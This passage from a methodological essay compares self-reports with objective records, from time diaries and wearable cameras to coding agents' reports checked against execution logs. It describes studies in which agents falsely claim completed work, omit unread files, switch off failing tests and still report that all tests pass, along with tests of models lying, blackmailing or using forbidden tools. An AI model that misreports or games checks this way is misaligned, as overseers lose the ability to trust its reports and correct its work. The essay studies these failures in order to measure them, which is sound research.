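The weakest assumption is that the two errors are unrelated. People who like to appear hard-working might inflate both their answers and their diaries. Part of the covariance would then be shared error, and the true differences between people would be smaller than they seem. Kan and Pudney recalculated the leisure coefficient with assumed correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 between the errors, and got −0.023, −0.030 and −0.049. Much higher correlations are impossible in these data, because the residuals correlate at only 0.35. The direction of the effect therefore stays the same in this test, but its size could be two to five times the uncorrected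 figure.

The method also assumes that people in the two surveys misreport in the same way. Kan and Pudney could check this only indirectly, by comparing how stylized answers varied with people's characteristics in each survey. Only one of 19 coefficients differed significantly, but a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all 19 were the same in both surveys.

### Smartphone use measured in five ways

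The *multitrait-multimethod design* does not require researchers to assume that any one instrument is right on average. They measure several behaviors, each by several methods, and estimate the quality of every method from the pattern of correlations. *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys* (Cernat, Keusch and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to 1,815 members of a German online panel who had let a company track their devices. The five behaviors were calling, messaging, taking photos, using social media and browsing the web. Three of the methods were survey questions: a five-point frequency scale, a seven-point one, and an open question about hours and minutes per day. The other two were the number of times a person did each activity and how long they spent on it, both taken from the tracking logs. Each person answered two of the three question types, in separate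 survey waves.

The model splits each measurement into three parts:

measurement = trait + method + random error

The trait is how much a person actually does something. The method part is an error that affects all behaviors measured the same way, such as a habit of picking high options on every seven-point scale. This error can make answers about calls correlate with answers about photos when both use the same scale. A survey answer about calls and a log of calls should correlate only because both measure calls. Comparing many pairs of both kinds lets the researcher estimate each part.

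Only about 35 percent of the variance reflected the trait. The logs did better than the survey questions overall, but they were poor for messages and photos. They missed anything people did on an untracked device or while tracking was paused, and they recorded which app people had open but not what they did in it.

For many of the behaviors, survey answers and logs hardly correlated. When Cernat and colleagues analyzed each source separately, its estimated quality was much higher, so the low overall figure comes mainly from disagreement between the sources. This disagreement might mean that both sources are bad, or that they measure different things, such as how much people feel they use their phones and how much they actually do. The model can't distinguish these explanations because it assumes that every method measures the same behavior. It also uses only variances, so it can't show whether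 people overstate their phone use on average.

In *Coordinates of Capability*, a conceptual paper, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a version for language models in which the methods are different ways of prompting, such as paraphrases or other languages. They exclude arithmetic and code, where changing one character can reverse the meaning, so their version leaves out much of what coding agents do.

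The 25-model study allows a very small version of this comparison for responsiveness, a trait that covers adapting to users and engaging with them. It has self-reports, human ratings and ratings by other language models. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings, although the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59. If the trait were all that linked the three measures, self-reports and human ratings should correlate at no less than 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.3. The observed 0.18 suggests that models describing themselves and models rating others share some error that people do not, though with 25 models the gap could also be due to chance.

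### An agent with 100 logs and 10,000 reports

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's reports. Suppose a company wants to know how many checks, such as tests and builds, its coding agent runs per task. It has both the closing report and the execution log for 100 randomly chosen tasks, but only the reports for another 10,000. All the numbers here are invented.

| 100 tasks with both records | Report | Log |
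|---|---|---|
| Mean number of checks | 12 | 9 |
| Variance | 50 | 36 |
| Covariance | 30 | 30 |
| Variance of random error | 20 | 6 |

The reports are three checks too high on average, so if the mean in the other 10,000 reports is 12.4, the corrected estimate is 9.4. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the name *prediction-powered inference* for this correction, which subtracts the average error in the small sample from the mean of the large one.

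Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 tasks. The difference between report and log has a variance of 50 + 36 − 2 × 30 = 26, which gives a 95 percent interval of 9.4 ± 1.0. The 100 logs alone would have given 9.0 ± 1.2. The 10,000 reports therefore add about as much precision as 36 more logs would.

A refinement gives the reports less weight when they are noisy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) takes the mean of the trusted measure and adds a weight times the difference between the less reliable measure's large-sample and small-sample means. With logs as the trusted measure and reports as the other, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives 9.2 ± 0.8, roughly the precision of 200 logs. More reports would hardly improve the precision, because it is limited by how well a report predicts its log.

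The company might also ask whether tasks with more checks lead to fewer complaints. Suppose the number of reported checks correlates with complaints at −0.20. The reliability of the reports is 30/50, or 0.6, so the correlation with the true number of checks would be −0.20/√0.6, or about −0.26.

A correction can succeed even if the reports contain no information. If the agent wrote "12 checks" after every task, subtracting three would still give the right average. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found something similar when it compared language models' grades with workers' ratings. Calibration almost eliminated the error in the estimated share of acceptable answers, but so did a constant that ignored the grades. Estimates that combined the grades with a small sample of workers' ratings were generally no more precise than estimates from those ratings alone.

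*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference can do worse than using human labels alone when there are very few of them, and sets a minimum of 15.

### What the log leaves out

A log can be right on average only about what it records. If the agent runs one script containing five tests, the log may show one command while the report correctly mentions five tests. This is the same problem as in the laundry example, and it would make the report look exaggerated.

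Researchers also have to turn raw logs into countable units. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) warns that the resulting records are increasingly constructed rather than directly observed, and may not be a faithful history of the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that grading introduces its own errors, for example when a judge gives different verdicts on the same behavior or a matching rule is too brittle.

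Whether a report is biased can also depend on what researchers count. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin's startup with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin would start normally, but the next attempt hung. The report was accurate as a count of tests but false as a claim that the plugin worked.

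### Errors in one direction

The error model allows for a bias plus random scatter, but errors in claims to have finished a task do not fit it. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' reports on building other agents with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With a yes-or-no question, this kind of error depends on the truth, because an agent can falsely claim completion only when the work is incomplete.

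In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

Suppose an agent reports all its finished reviews as finished, along with 70 percent of its unfinished ones. If it actually finishes 30 percent of reviews, it will report finishing 79 percent, a bias of 49 points. If it improves and finishes 80 percent, it will report finishing 94 percent, a bias of 14 points. The agent is just as likely as before to misreport an unfinished review, but subtracting the old bias from the new figure would give 45 percent instead of 80.

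A better correction uses the rate of false claims directly:

true share = (reported share − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70)

The corrected share is (0.94 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.80, which is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this type of correction remains valid when the true share changes, provided the error rates stay the same. However, the correction is fragile because dividing by 0.30 more than triples any error in the reported share.

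### When the reporter and the grader share errors

Many studies use a language model to check reports against logs, so the model's errors may well be related to the errors in the reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested their model grader on 99 claims from agents' reports. It accepted 67 percent, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36 percent. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the grader accepted a claim that the person rejected. The grader came from the same model family as most of the agents, but the researchers had no grader from another family for comparison, so they could not tell whether that was the reason.

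*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence. When a model grades others, it tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Each grader therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a model grader with the same variance replaces the log, and its errors correlate at 0.5 with those in the reports. The covariance rises from 30 to about 35.5. The calculation then puts the grader's error variance at 0.5 instead of 6, which makes the grader look almost perfect and the reports look more reliable than they are. The comparison also misses any bias that the grader and the reports share. If the grader counts two checks too many, reports that are three checks too high appear to be only one too high.

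Adding graders does not remove the errors they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

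Independence can also fail without a model grader, if the model reports on itself in the same conversation as the behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that some models became much less inclined to agree with users just to please them after describing themselves as independent. The effect vanished when the questionnaire was in a separate session, and three models almost reversed their behavior. Other tasks showed no such change. Where the change does occur, reactivity produces part of the agreement between report and behavior.

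### Corrections after a model update

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that a correction can be reused only if the checked cases come from the same population as the rest and nothing relevant changes between checking and use. It calls such drift the main way corrections fail in production.

The average bias can change if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the average bias of three checks came from 80 short tasks with a bias of two and 20 long ones with a bias of seven. If half of the 10,000 later tasks are long, the average bias is 4.5, and the corrected mean should be 7.9 rather than 9.4. The company could predict the bias from each task's characteristics, as Kan and Pudney did, but it would have only 20 long tasks to estimate the larger bias.

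Bias is harder to correct for when the model is new, because the errors can change even if the tasks do not. Fiedler gives an example in which two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but one model grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A correction that used separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

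These examples involved graders rather than self-reports. Self-reports are subject to an added difficulty, because the behavior being reported can also change. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior to improve their self-predictions, but the training also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends testing the old correction on every new model by applying it to a fresh sample with trusted labels and checking whether the average remaining error is zero. The company in the example would need new logs for this. With another 100 logs, it could still easily miss a change in bias of less than about 1.4 checks per task.

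## Reports checked against records, cameras and logs

Correcting reports requires a trustworthy record for at least some of them. For time diaries, the fullest such record comes from CAPTURE-24, an Oxford project in which people kept a diary and wore a camera on the same day. Earlier studies filmed single activities. In one published in 1972, researchers put a video camera on top of the television in 20 American homes and compared the footage with viewing diaries.

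### One day, recorded twice

CAPTURE-24 recruited 148 volunteers in Oxfordshire through advertisements, clubs, professional networks and word of mouth. Of these, 131 returned a usable diary and usable pictures. They were not typical of the British population. Harms and colleagues report that 72 percent had been to university, compared with 28 percent nationally.

Participants kept the standard European diary, which starts at 4 a.m. and divides the next 24 hours into ten-minute slots. They described their main activity and up to three simultaneous ones in their own words. The researchers encouraged them to fill in the diary throughout the day, but most waited until the evening or the next morning. They wore the camera on a lanyard or clipped to their clothes, and it took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds and recorded no sound. Within four days, each participant spent about an hour going through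 the pictures with an interviewer and explaining what was happening in them. The same coder then coded the diaries and the pictures separately.

The two records were close when averaged over everyone. The researchers sorted the day into 33 activities and compared the mean times for 31 of them, leaving out sleep and paid work because their long hours would have dominated the result. The correlation between the two sets of means was 0.975.

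This test is easy to do well on, because any sensible record will show that people spend more time eating than listening to the radio, and such differences alone raise the correlation. Comparing the means directly is more informative. When Harms and colleagues grouped the day into ten broad activities, the diary and camera means differed by less than 10 percent in eight of them, including unpaid work. Unpaid work includes housework, so the result supports Kan and Pudney's assumption that diaries of housework are right on average.

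The diary and camera records agreed less well for one person's day. The correlation between them was at least 0.7 for 21 of the 33 activities, and at least 0.9 for nine. It was below 0.5 for some activities that take up very little of the day, such as resting (8 minutes on average in the camera record) and listening to the radio or recordings (2 minutes). A five-minute error hardly matters for sleep but can be larger than the total for the radio. When compared slot by slot, the two records showed different broad categories of activity a quarter of the time. These errors mostly cancel out over 131 people, so the diary is much better for describing a group than one of its members.

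### Breakfast with a phone

The largest difference was in eating, which averaged 74 minutes a day in the diaries and 55 in the camera record. The diaries also showed more television watching, at 75 minutes compared with 64. People often eat or watch television while doing something else.

Suppose Daniel has breakfast from 8:00 to 8:20 while reading messages and talking to his daughter. He writes "breakfast" in both ten-minute slots of his diary. In the first slot, the pictures show him eating for four minutes, reading messages for three and talking for three. In the second, he eats for four minutes and reads for six. The coder splits the meal into episodes, starting a new one whenever an activity fills three pictures in a row. To make the pictures comparable with the diary, the researchers then regrouped the episodes into ten-minute slots and treated the longest activity in each slot as the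 main one. Daniel's first slot becomes eating and his second becomes reading messages. His eating time is 20 minutes in the diary, 10 minutes in the camera slots and 8 minutes when counted directly from the pictures.

Daniel remembers the 20 minutes correctly, but he thinks of them all as breakfast, while the coder sees a series of separate activities. The camera also points wherever its wearer faces, so when the wearer turns to talk to a companion, the plate leaves the picture and the coder may record a conversation instead of a meal.

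The size and even the direction of the error depend on what counts as eating. In Harms and colleagues' version of the data, eating averages 72 minutes in the diaries and 54 in the camera record, so the diarists seem to overstate it by a third. If every time slot that includes any eating is counted in full, the camera total rises to 115 minutes, and the diarists seem to understate it by more than a third. The 115-minute total is clearly too high, because eating a single biscuit can make a whole slot count as eating.

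### Who interpreted the pictures

The interviews filled gaps in the camera record but also made it less independent of the diary. The coder used interview notes to decide which of two simultaneous activities was the main one. Participants had already written their diaries for the same day, so someone who had wrongly recorded an hour for lunch might repeat the error to the interviewer, and the two records would then agree. Participants could also turn the camera off and delete pictures in private before the interviewer saw them.

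These shared errors probably don't explain most of the agreement. Many activities are obvious from the pictures, and the two records disagreed about eating, which they wouldn't have done if people had just repeated their diaries in the interviews. But wearing a camera may also have made people keep a more careful diary than usual, and the study had no group without cameras for comparison.

### Screen time and television news

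Phones record their own use, so researchers can check self-reports for far more people than a camera study can cover. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had both self-reports and logs of digital media use. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, the average correlation was 0.38, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.42. People's answers accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in the logs. Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which researchers sometimes treat as a measure of heavy use, had a correlation of 0.25 with logged use.

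There was no consistent bias to subtract either. In 49 comparisons of means, the self-reported figure was too high 23 times, too low 23 times, and within 5 percent of the logged figure three times. In one small study, 45 people reported an average of 73 minutes and their logs showed an average of four, but the two measures correlated at 0.87. Their answers would therefore rank people well by time spent on the activity, even though they greatly overstated that time.

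Most of these self-reports were single estimates rather than diaries, and phone use consists of many brief episodes that are hard to remember separately. The errors may also be related to the variables researchers want to study. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used media, and one in which it depended on their well-being. Such errors could create a false link between screen time and well-being or hide a real one. The logs also have faults. They can count an app running in the background as use, and people may change their habits when they know software is tracking them.

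An automatic record doesn't resolve disagreements about definitions. Prior (2013), in *The Challenge of Measuring Media Exposure*, examined a survey from the 2008 American presidential election that asked which programs people watched "regularly", meaning at least once a month. Between 34 and 35 percent chose Fox News. The ratings company Nielsen, which had meters on the televisions of about 10,000 households, found a smaller audience, but the size of the gap depends on the definition of a viewer.

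| Minimum viewing of Fox News | Share of American adults in 2008 (%) |
|---|---|
| One hour in two weeks | 10–13 |
| One hour a month (Prior's estimate) | 21–23 |
| Six minutes a month | 26–30 |

The survey's estimate looks only slightly too high under the loosest definition of a regular viewer. Prior objects that this definition includes anyone who saw six minutes in a month, even if some of that was commercials, which is not what the survey was meant to measure. The survey and the meters also covered different people, so comparing them can't show which respondents misreported their viewing.

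### False claims in agents' reports

A coding agent's execution log is more detailed than a phone log because it contains every command and its result. Yang and colleagues used such logs to check 435 reports, each from a different real coding session. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point, and a second verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37 percent, and three or more in 57. The rate per claim was lower, about one in five, judging by the precision and recall they give for an automatic detector tested on 2,356 claims from these reports.

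Yang and colleagues also classified the errors in 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unfounded after users challenged them. A claim could belong to more than one category.

| Type of error | Share of the 339 claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Overstates what the work achieved | 69 |
| Misreports a number, an action or the result of a check | 13 |
| Gives a wrong or unproven technical explanation | 12 |
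| Credits real work or evidence to the wrong file, version or source | 8 |

Only 13 of these claims, about 4 percent, were wrong about what the agent had done or when, so invented actions seem much less common than inflated results. In a typical case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The user had not received the change they were waiting for. But this collection contains only errors that somebody noticed, and users may notice a broken feature more readily than an invented check.

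Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give examples of agents reporting actions they had not taken. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed code change) after only inspecting an earlier run and reading some files. Only 36 percent of the claims they checked by hand passed, but this figure does not apply to agents' reports in general, because the sample left out claims that simple matching rules had already settled.

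They also found that reports drift toward the agent's original plan. In 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, they compared the order of the actions in each. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log, with a correlation of 0.55. This could explain why agents report steps they planned but didn't take. The measure is coarse because a typical report makes only four claims, and it doesn't measure intent.

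*AgentSWE* tested reports about building other agents. In six cases, the record contradicted a report on a newly created agent, and four of those reports gave assurances about code that had never run in its final form. The study also checked claims made by the agents produced in one set of tasks, which involved editing existing agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent, the logs or output files contradicted a claim the new agent made in at least one test case.

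### What the reports leave out

A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested 12 models on five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. In each task, the agent had to review a set of files small enough for the model to take in at once, and describe how it had chosen what to cover. The agent left at least one file unread in 774 of the 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of those 774 runs it falsely claimed a complete review, in 28 percent it did not mention the unread files, and in 20 percent it admitted that it had not read everything.

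Counting only false claims would have ranked the models in the wrong order. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10 percent of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 59 percent. But in another 66 percent of Grok's incomplete runs, its reports didn't mention that the review was incomplete, an omission Opus never made. When both kinds of misleading report are counted, Opus has the lowest rate of the twelve models, at 59 percent, and Grok's is 76 percent.

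Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, and those that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. When agents admitted that their review was incomplete, however, their users at least knew that there was more to check. The rates may not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

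Omissions are harder to measure when the task has no list of files to check the report against. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the share of logged actions that each report referred to and found an average of 9.4 percent across 5,115 sessions. However, the median session had 59 actions, the median report had four claims, and their method matched each claim to at most one action. Even a completely honest report of four claims could therefore cover no more than 7 percent of a 59-action log. Most users would also not want to read about all 59 actions.

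Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a better test in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They checked what a reader could learn from the reports. They extracted facts from the full records of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts, risks and decisions, and turned them into 4,799 questions. A language model then answered the same questions from different material, and a second model graded the answers.

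| Source of the answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0 |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 73.6 |
| The full record | 92.7 |
| The agent itself, asked directly | 93.6 |

Overall, the full record scored 41 points higher than the reports. The gap was still 35 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, so failed work was not the only cause. On 125 questions that two language models independently judged relevant to a supervisor, the reports scored 55 percent and the full record 91 percent, so the gap did not consist mainly of trivia.

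More than half of the missing information concerned things the reports mentioned too briefly to be useful. One report mentioned a test with a fake database program but did not identify the two scripts involved or describe what each did. Adding the evidence for a missing fact raised scores by 19 points, while adding only a mention of the fact made no measurable difference. Any scoring method that counts a mention as disclosure will therefore make reports look more complete than they are.

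The last row of the table is the most encouraging, because the agents could supply nearly all of this information when asked. But Xu and colleagues generated the questions automatically from the full record, so each one already pointed to something that had happened. A supervisor who has read only the report may not know that a test failed, and so may have no reason to ask why.

### Scoring one report

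An invented example shows how to score false claims and omissions together. A user asks an agent to correct the date format in three exports (invoices, reports and payroll) and to run the tests. The agent finishes and reports: "The date format is fixed in all three exports. I ran the full test suite and all tests pass. The changes are on the date-fix branch. A library update caused the bug."

The first step is to split the report into claims and look for each one in the log.

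| Claim | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All three exports are fixed | Successful fixes to invoices and reports, none to payroll | False |
| The agent ran the full test suite | Two full runs | Supported |
| All tests pass | Six failures in the first run, which the agent switched off before the second | Unsupported |
| The changes are on the date-fix branch | A successful upload to that branch | Supported |
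| A library update caused the bug | No check of the library | Unsupported |

Three of the five claims are false or unsupported, a rate of 60 percent.

The second step needs a list of what the user ought to know, which the researcher should write before reading the agent's report. In this example, the list has six facts: the agent fixed the invoices, fixed the reports, left payroll alone, saw six tests fail, switched those tests off and uploaded the changes. The agent's report includes only the first two and the last, so it omits three.

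Suppose the agent had done the same work but written a different report. A vague one might read: "I worked on the date format. The changes are on the date-fix branch." A full one might read: "I fixed the invoice and report exports but not payroll. Six tests failed, so I switched them off. The changes are on the date-fix branch."

| Report | False or unsupported claims | Facts omitted |
|---|---|---|
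| Original | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Vague | 0 of 2 | 5 of 6 |
| Full | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

A score based only on false claims would be the same for the vague report and the full one. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents on such a score would encourage them to leave things out. They propose a test much like this one, in which the work stays the same and only the report changes.

### How the rules change the score

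The 60 percent in the example depends partly on the rules. If the researcher splits the first claim into one claim per export, two of the three are true and the rate falls to three in seven, or 43 percent. If only direct contradictions count, and a grader reading literally accepts "all tests pass" because nothing failed in the last run, the rate falls to one in five. If the unit is the whole report, as in Yang and colleagues' figure of 37 percent, the example counts as one bad report. The omission rate depends just as much on the rules. If the log had 40 actions and the grader matched four of them to claims, the report would omit 90 percent of the log instead of half of the important facts.

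Published studies differ in which reports they count as unsupported. *AgentSWE* counts a builder's report only if the records contradict it, while Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the records establish. Even a single rule leaves room for judgment. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before and the command had succeeded, so the human annotators accepted the claim. The automatic detector rejected it because the agent had never checked that the file was there.

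An automatic checker's accuracy also depends on its instructions. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent of those the annotators had marked. When they gave it a procedure based on their list of error types, it caught 87 percent and raised fewer false alarms.

In the file-review study, a file counted as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's working text. Under that lenient rule, 68 percent of runs were incomplete. Requiring every line would have raised the figure to 81 percent.

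The log also can't show whether the agent used a line it opened, just as a photograph of a newspaper beside a plate can't show whether anyone was reading it. The planted defects give some reassurance that agents did use what they opened. When all the evidence for a defect had appeared in front of an agent, it reported the defect 83 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent otherwise.

Logs are least informative about results, partly because they usually end before anyone uses the software. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of their 395 challenged claims because the surviving records did not show the state of the work. Dropping such claims skews the sample toward well-documented mistakes, while counting them as true would overstate the agents' accuracy.

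### Training models to confess

Since agents can often describe a problem when asked, one remedy is to train them to describe it without being asked. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, discuss a method OpenAI has developed for this. After its ordinary answer, the model writes a confession, which training rewards only for honesty. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, they compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. A model that cheated on the task can earn a reward for admitting it and still keep any reward it got by cheating. They hypothesize that models will then have no reason to hide anything in the confession.

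A separate reward for honest admissions addresses one suspected cause of false reports. If training rewards work that looks finished, admitting a problem in the ordinary report may lower the model's reward, and the separate reward removes that penalty. It should help most when the agent already has the evidence, as when it has left files unopened or switched off a failing test. It can do less for the agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository, because that agent discovered the mistake only when it looked again after the user complained.

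An earlier attempt by OpenAI shows why the results need checking on new tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that the company reduced its o3 model's false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 94 percent of their incomplete file reviews.

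Confessions can be scored like the report on the date format, by comparing them with logs to count the violations they leave out and the ones they admit to that never happened. The second count matters more for confessions than for ordinary reports. The records in *AgentSWE* contradicted no admission of failure, but those agents had no separate reward for confessing.

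## Whether a report is about the reporter

An agent that writes "I ran the tests before finishing" may be right only because nearly every coding agent runs the tests. The cross-matching test compares every report with every reporter's record, so it can show whether a report reflects what that particular agent did or what coding agents generally do. Comparing the report only with the agent's own log can't show this.

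### Three diaries and three cameras

Suppose Ana, Ben and Eva each keep a diary and wear a camera for a day.

| Hours | Paid work | Housework | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's camera | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana's diary | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben's camera | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben's diary | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Eva's camera | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Eva's diary | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Ben's diary has an hour too much work and an hour too little television, so it is two hours away from his camera record. Adding up the differences in the same way for every pairing of a diary with a camera record gives nine distances.

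| | Ana's camera | Ben's camera | Eva's camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's diary | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben's diary | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Eva's diary | 11 | 8 | 2 |

Ben's and Eva's diaries are equally accurate, since each differs from its owner's record by two hours. But Eva's diary doesn't fit anyone else's day, while Ben's fits Ana's day better than his own. Ben may have written down an ordinary working day without remembering much about this particular one.

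On average, the diaries differ from their owners' records by 1.7 hours and from other people's records by 7 hours, a self-advantage of 5.3 hours. Without Eva, whose day was unusual, both averages are 1.5 hours and the self-advantage is zero. The result of a cross-matching test therefore depends on how much the people in it differ.

### The CAPTURE-24 matrix

The CAPTURE-24 researchers ran this test on the diaries and camera records of all 131 participants. They squared the difference in time for each of 33 activities, added the squares and took the square root, which gave a 131-by-131 table of distances.

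All but one of the diaries were closer to their owner's camera record than to the average of the other people's. This is an easy standard to meet, because some of the other people had very different days. A stricter standard is that the owner's record be the closest of all 131, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time by chance. Most of the 100 or so participants whose two records agreed best met this standard. Among the remaining 30, another person's camera record was closer more and more often as agreement fell.

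Some of those people may have kept poor diaries. Others may have recorded one main activity where the camera showed several at once. The researchers set aside the weaker diaries, judged by missing time and low episode counts, which left 100. For 90 of these, the owner's camera record was the closest match or within 15 units of the closest, where one unit is a one-minute difference in a single activity.

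So most diaries describe the diarist's own day. But squaring the differences gives the most weight to activities on which people differ by hours, such as paid work. A diary can match its owner's day best largely because it gets the length of the working day right, so the matrix gives little evidence about whether the diary is right about listening to the radio.

### Asking models to predict their own behavior

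Blandfort and Pawar used cross-matching and several related controls to test what models say about their own tendencies. They measured behavior in nine evaluations:

- favoring one demographic group in decisions such as loans and parole
- answering exam questions correctly
- abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back
- choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
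- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking the booking rules in a simulated airline service
- handing the airline's customer over to a human
- resorting to blackmail, leaks or worse in a staged conflict at work

The study had twelve model entries but only nine underlying models. Six entries were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

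Each evaluation consists of many conditions. For pushback, a condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The model predicts a rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that gives in more often on law than on chemistry, and predicts this difference, can therefore score well even if all its predictions are too low. Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording of their questions using some of the conditions, wrote down the results they expected, and then scored the model's predictions once on the remaining conditions.

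Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to pushback 0 percent of the time on every subject. Identical predictions can't rank the subjects, so their correlation with its behavior was counted as zero. When Llama saw the exact questions, the correlation was 0.20. The average behavior of the other models, which requires no self-report from Llama, predicted Llama's behavior better, with a correlation of 0.37.

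The table gives averages across models and evaluations. The two rows that use the model's past record leave out the workplace conflict.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured behavior |
|---|---|
| *Given a description of the situation* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| *Given the model's measured behavior in other conditions* | |
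| The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| An outside model, about the model | 0.28 |
| *Given the exact test items* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| *Without asking anyone* | |
| Other models' measured behavior (averaged) | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, the generic-agent question did about as well as the question about the model, with a difference of 0.03 in favor of the generic question (95 percent interval from 0.10 in its favor to 0.03 against it). First-person questions also made the answers more flattering.

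Averaging reduces random error, which partly explains the 0.35 for other models' answers, the result that looks most damaging. The average would probably do better than a single model's answer even if each model's answer contained a little information specific to that model.

Cross-matching avoids this problem by comparing one model's answers with one model's behavior at a time. Models' predictions from the exact items correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of 0.02. (The 0.27 is higher than the 0.24 in the table because this analysis leaves out constant answers.) The advantage was larger in the conditions used to choose the wording, but in the new conditions it fell from 0.21 to −0.11 for forbidden tools and from 0.17 to 0.03 for exam accuracy.

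Blandfort and Pawar also had six models make predictions about one another by name. All five of the other models predicted Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from descriptions of exam subjects better than Llama predicted its own. Their correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.50, compared with Llama's 0.07.

When the models saw the exact exam questions, they predicted their own accuracy better than other models' accuracy, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.21. But a model's predictions about *another* model correlated more strongly with its own accuracy (0.28) than with the other model's. Reading a question probably starts the model working on it, and the difficulty it has then affects its prediction, whichever model the prediction is about. People do something similar when they judge how hard a crossword will be for a friend by how hard they find it themselves. The model therefore has some information about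 its own behavior, but it does not seem to recognize that the information is about itself.

Models were also no better at predicting themselves than at predicting each other when they had records of past behavior. Each of the six models read its own measured behavior and that of the other five, then predicted how each would behave in new conditions. The correlation between predicted and measured behavior averaged 0.24 when models predicted themselves and 0.25 when they predicted the others.

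### When there is little to know

Models mostly find the same exam subjects difficult. A model that described its own strengths perfectly would therefore also describe most other models, and its self-advantage would be small. To estimate how much there was to know about each model, Blandfort and Pawar used this formula:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behavior / noise ceiling)²

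Suppose even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only 0.75 with this model's behavior (the noise ceiling), and the other models' average behavior reaches 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.75 gives 0.8, and squaring that gives 0.64. The other models' average therefore accounts for 64 percent of the reliable variation, and the remaining 36 percent is specific to this model.

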